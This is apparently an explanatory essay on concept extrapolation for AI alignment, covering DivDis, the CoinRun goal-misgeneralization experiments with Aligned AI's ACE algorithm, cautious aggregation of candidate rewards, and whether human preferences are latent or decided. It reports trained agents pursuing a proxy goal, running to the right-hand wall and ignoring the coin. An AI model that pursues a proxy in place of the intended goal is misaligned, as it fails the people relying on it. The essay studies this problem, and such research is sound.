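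The result depends on the assumption about groups. If three medicines are safe in every pair but poisonous together, none of the 211 combinations would reveal the danger. The guarantee therefore requires another form of realizability, an assumption about how attributes combine.

### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong proposes to remedy splintering with concept extrapolation, which *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) describes as extending a concept beyond a model splinter. This is called value extrapolation when the concept is a goal or a value. The learner follows the unanimity rule, acting where its candidates agree and asking where they differ, but its candidates are a few deliberately different extensions of the concept instead of every rule that fits the labels.

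To see how a learner might generate candidate concepts, suppose its labelled photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, while its unlabelled photographs show each animal equally often on each background. Four rules fit the labels and use only these two features: "cow", "grass", "cow or grass" and "cow and grass". *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes an existing method, DivDis, which trains one network with several outputs and penalises the mutual information between their predictions on unlabelled data (how much one prediction reveals about another). On these unlabelled photographs, two outputs that both use "cow" share 1 bit, "cow" and "cow or grass" share 0.31 bits, and "cow" and "grass" share none. The penalty therefore pushes two outputs towards "cow" and "grass".

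This depends on the unlabelled data and the number of outputs. If the unlabelled data also contained only cows on grass and camels on sand, every pair of rules that fits would share 1 bit, and the penalty would be the same for all of them. If the cows in the labelled photographs were also all behind fences, two outputs could learn "grass" and "fence" and leave out the animal. The intended concept would again be missing from the candidates, and the person would have to choose between two wrong answers.

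Evidence from image tasks is thin. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman applied a method from their company, Aligned AI, to tank pictures whose labels also matched the weather, and reported that it automatically separated the two possible meanings of the labels. They left the technical details to a later paper, so other researchers had little to check. Armstrong and colleagues also cite a 2020 comparison in which various methods for handling unfamiliar images did little better than ordinary training.

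### The coin and the right-hand wall

The best-documented test uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding lava and monsters. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduced the test in 2021. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the trained agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

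Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. The agent often ended up jumping against the right-hand wall and ignoring a coin behind it. They then had their algorithm, ACE, explore 50 of the new levels without rewards and save images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right and one for reaching the coin. One version of the agent maximised the average of the two. For the other, a person looked at an image of success under each candidate and picked the correct reward. The agent then trained on that reward for 100,000 steps.

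| Agent | Information from the new levels | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Moves right at random | None | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | None | 59.13% |
| Average of both rewards | Images | 65.42% |
| Reward that a person chose | Images and one answer | 71.70% |

With 50,000 test levels, the random choice of levels shifts the results by only about 0.2 percentage points either way, so it doesn't explain the differences. One answer from a person improved the result by 6 percentage points, but the agent still missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels. Armstrong and colleagues didn't train a comparison agent on the true reward in the new levels, so it is unclear how many of those misses were due to lava and monsters. The algorithm is proprietary, and the paper reports no other test of it.

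An easier fix exists for this game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with the coin at varying positions in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. This works if the designer knows which feature to vary. Concept extrapolation is meant for designers who don't, but it still needs the new environment to contain cases where the features do not occur together.

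Averaging the candidates worked in CoinRun because an agent can often fetch the coin and then go right, but it works less well when the goals conflict. Suppose one plan scores 10 under one extension and −6 under the other, and a second plan scores 1 under both. The average favours the first plan, by 2 to 1, though that plan may be a disaster. Armstrong suggests that a system should grow more cautious as its goal splinters, for example by judging each plan by its lowest score under any natural extension. It can also avoid situations in which the extensions disagree, just as people can avoid having to decide how to treat a race of willing slaves by not creating one.

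In CoinRun and in the tank pictures, the designers knew exactly what they meant. Their labels didn't capture the concept, but one more answer was enough to specify it. Armstrong distinguishes this from preferences that are "fundamentally underdefined", for which he says asking for feedback is not enough. These experiments don't test underdefined preferences.

### Finding an answer or making one

On one view, a person who hesitates over a new case already has an answer that she would find by thinking it through. The intended concept is then the rule that labels every input with the answer she would reach this way, and the problem is realizable if the hypothesis class can express that rule. On the other view, she decides when the question comes up, and until then there is no label for the learner to find.

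Legal philosophers have argued over a similar question. H. L. A. Hart held that when legal rules do not settle a case, judges make new law within limits. Ronald Dworkin replied that judges in such cases work from principles that underlie the existing rules or can be extrapolated from them. Their views differ on whether a judge who has to decide which of two women is a child's legal mother, when the rules do not settle it, makes law or discovers it.

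The two views call for different questions. If the answer is latent, the learner should treat each reply as a noisy measurement. It can choose informative questions, rephrase them and allow time for thought. If a woman's quick replies match her considered view 80 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, the majority of three replies matches it about 90 per cent of the time. Once the learner can predict her considered view reliably enough, it no longer needs to ask.

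When a person has to decide whether a concept covers a new case, the learner should explain what depends on the answer. "Is she the mother?" is a poor question because it leaves out what the answer will be used for. A clinic tracing an inherited disease needs the woman who produced the egg, while a hospital checking for complications of pregnancy needs the woman who carried the child. The learner should ask even when it can predict the reply, since predicting a decision doesn't give it the right to make one. It has to word the question carefully, because the wording may influence the decision. If the person later changes their mind, neither answer need be a mistake, so the learner should record the date and purpose of each.

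The meaning of disagreement between people also depends on whether they share one latent concept. If they do, their replies are all evidence about that concept. When eleven people are each right 70 per cent of the time, independently, the majority is right 92 per cent of the time, so the learner can treat the minority as mistaken. If each person has their own latent concept, pooling their replies may produce a rule that none of them meant, and the learner needs a separate hypothesis for each person.

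If people are deciding how a word applies to a new case, a majority is not evidence that its answer is correct, though they may agree to let it settle the matter. Shapiro and Roberts describe three ways in which speakers deal with a new case: they can decide it one way, let the word have different meanings for different groups, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". A learner can support the last two by keeping several rules and asking which one applies, which would remove many disagreements about the word. It would not resolve a custody dispute in which two women want the same child. A learner that averaged people's answers would implicitly take a side, so the people involved need a fair procedure, such as a court, before the learner acts.

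Nobody has shown which view is right in general, and both may hold for different parts of one concept, as Armstrong's remarks on happiness suggest. If a person's replies stay the same across wordings, orders and days, that suggests a settled answer, while replies that keep changing may mean that there is no settled answer or that the person is careless. Asking her to decide something that is already settled wastes some of her time. Assuming an answer is settled when she has yet to decide is the more serious mistake when the action can't be undone, because the system can then choose for her and act before she has considered the question.
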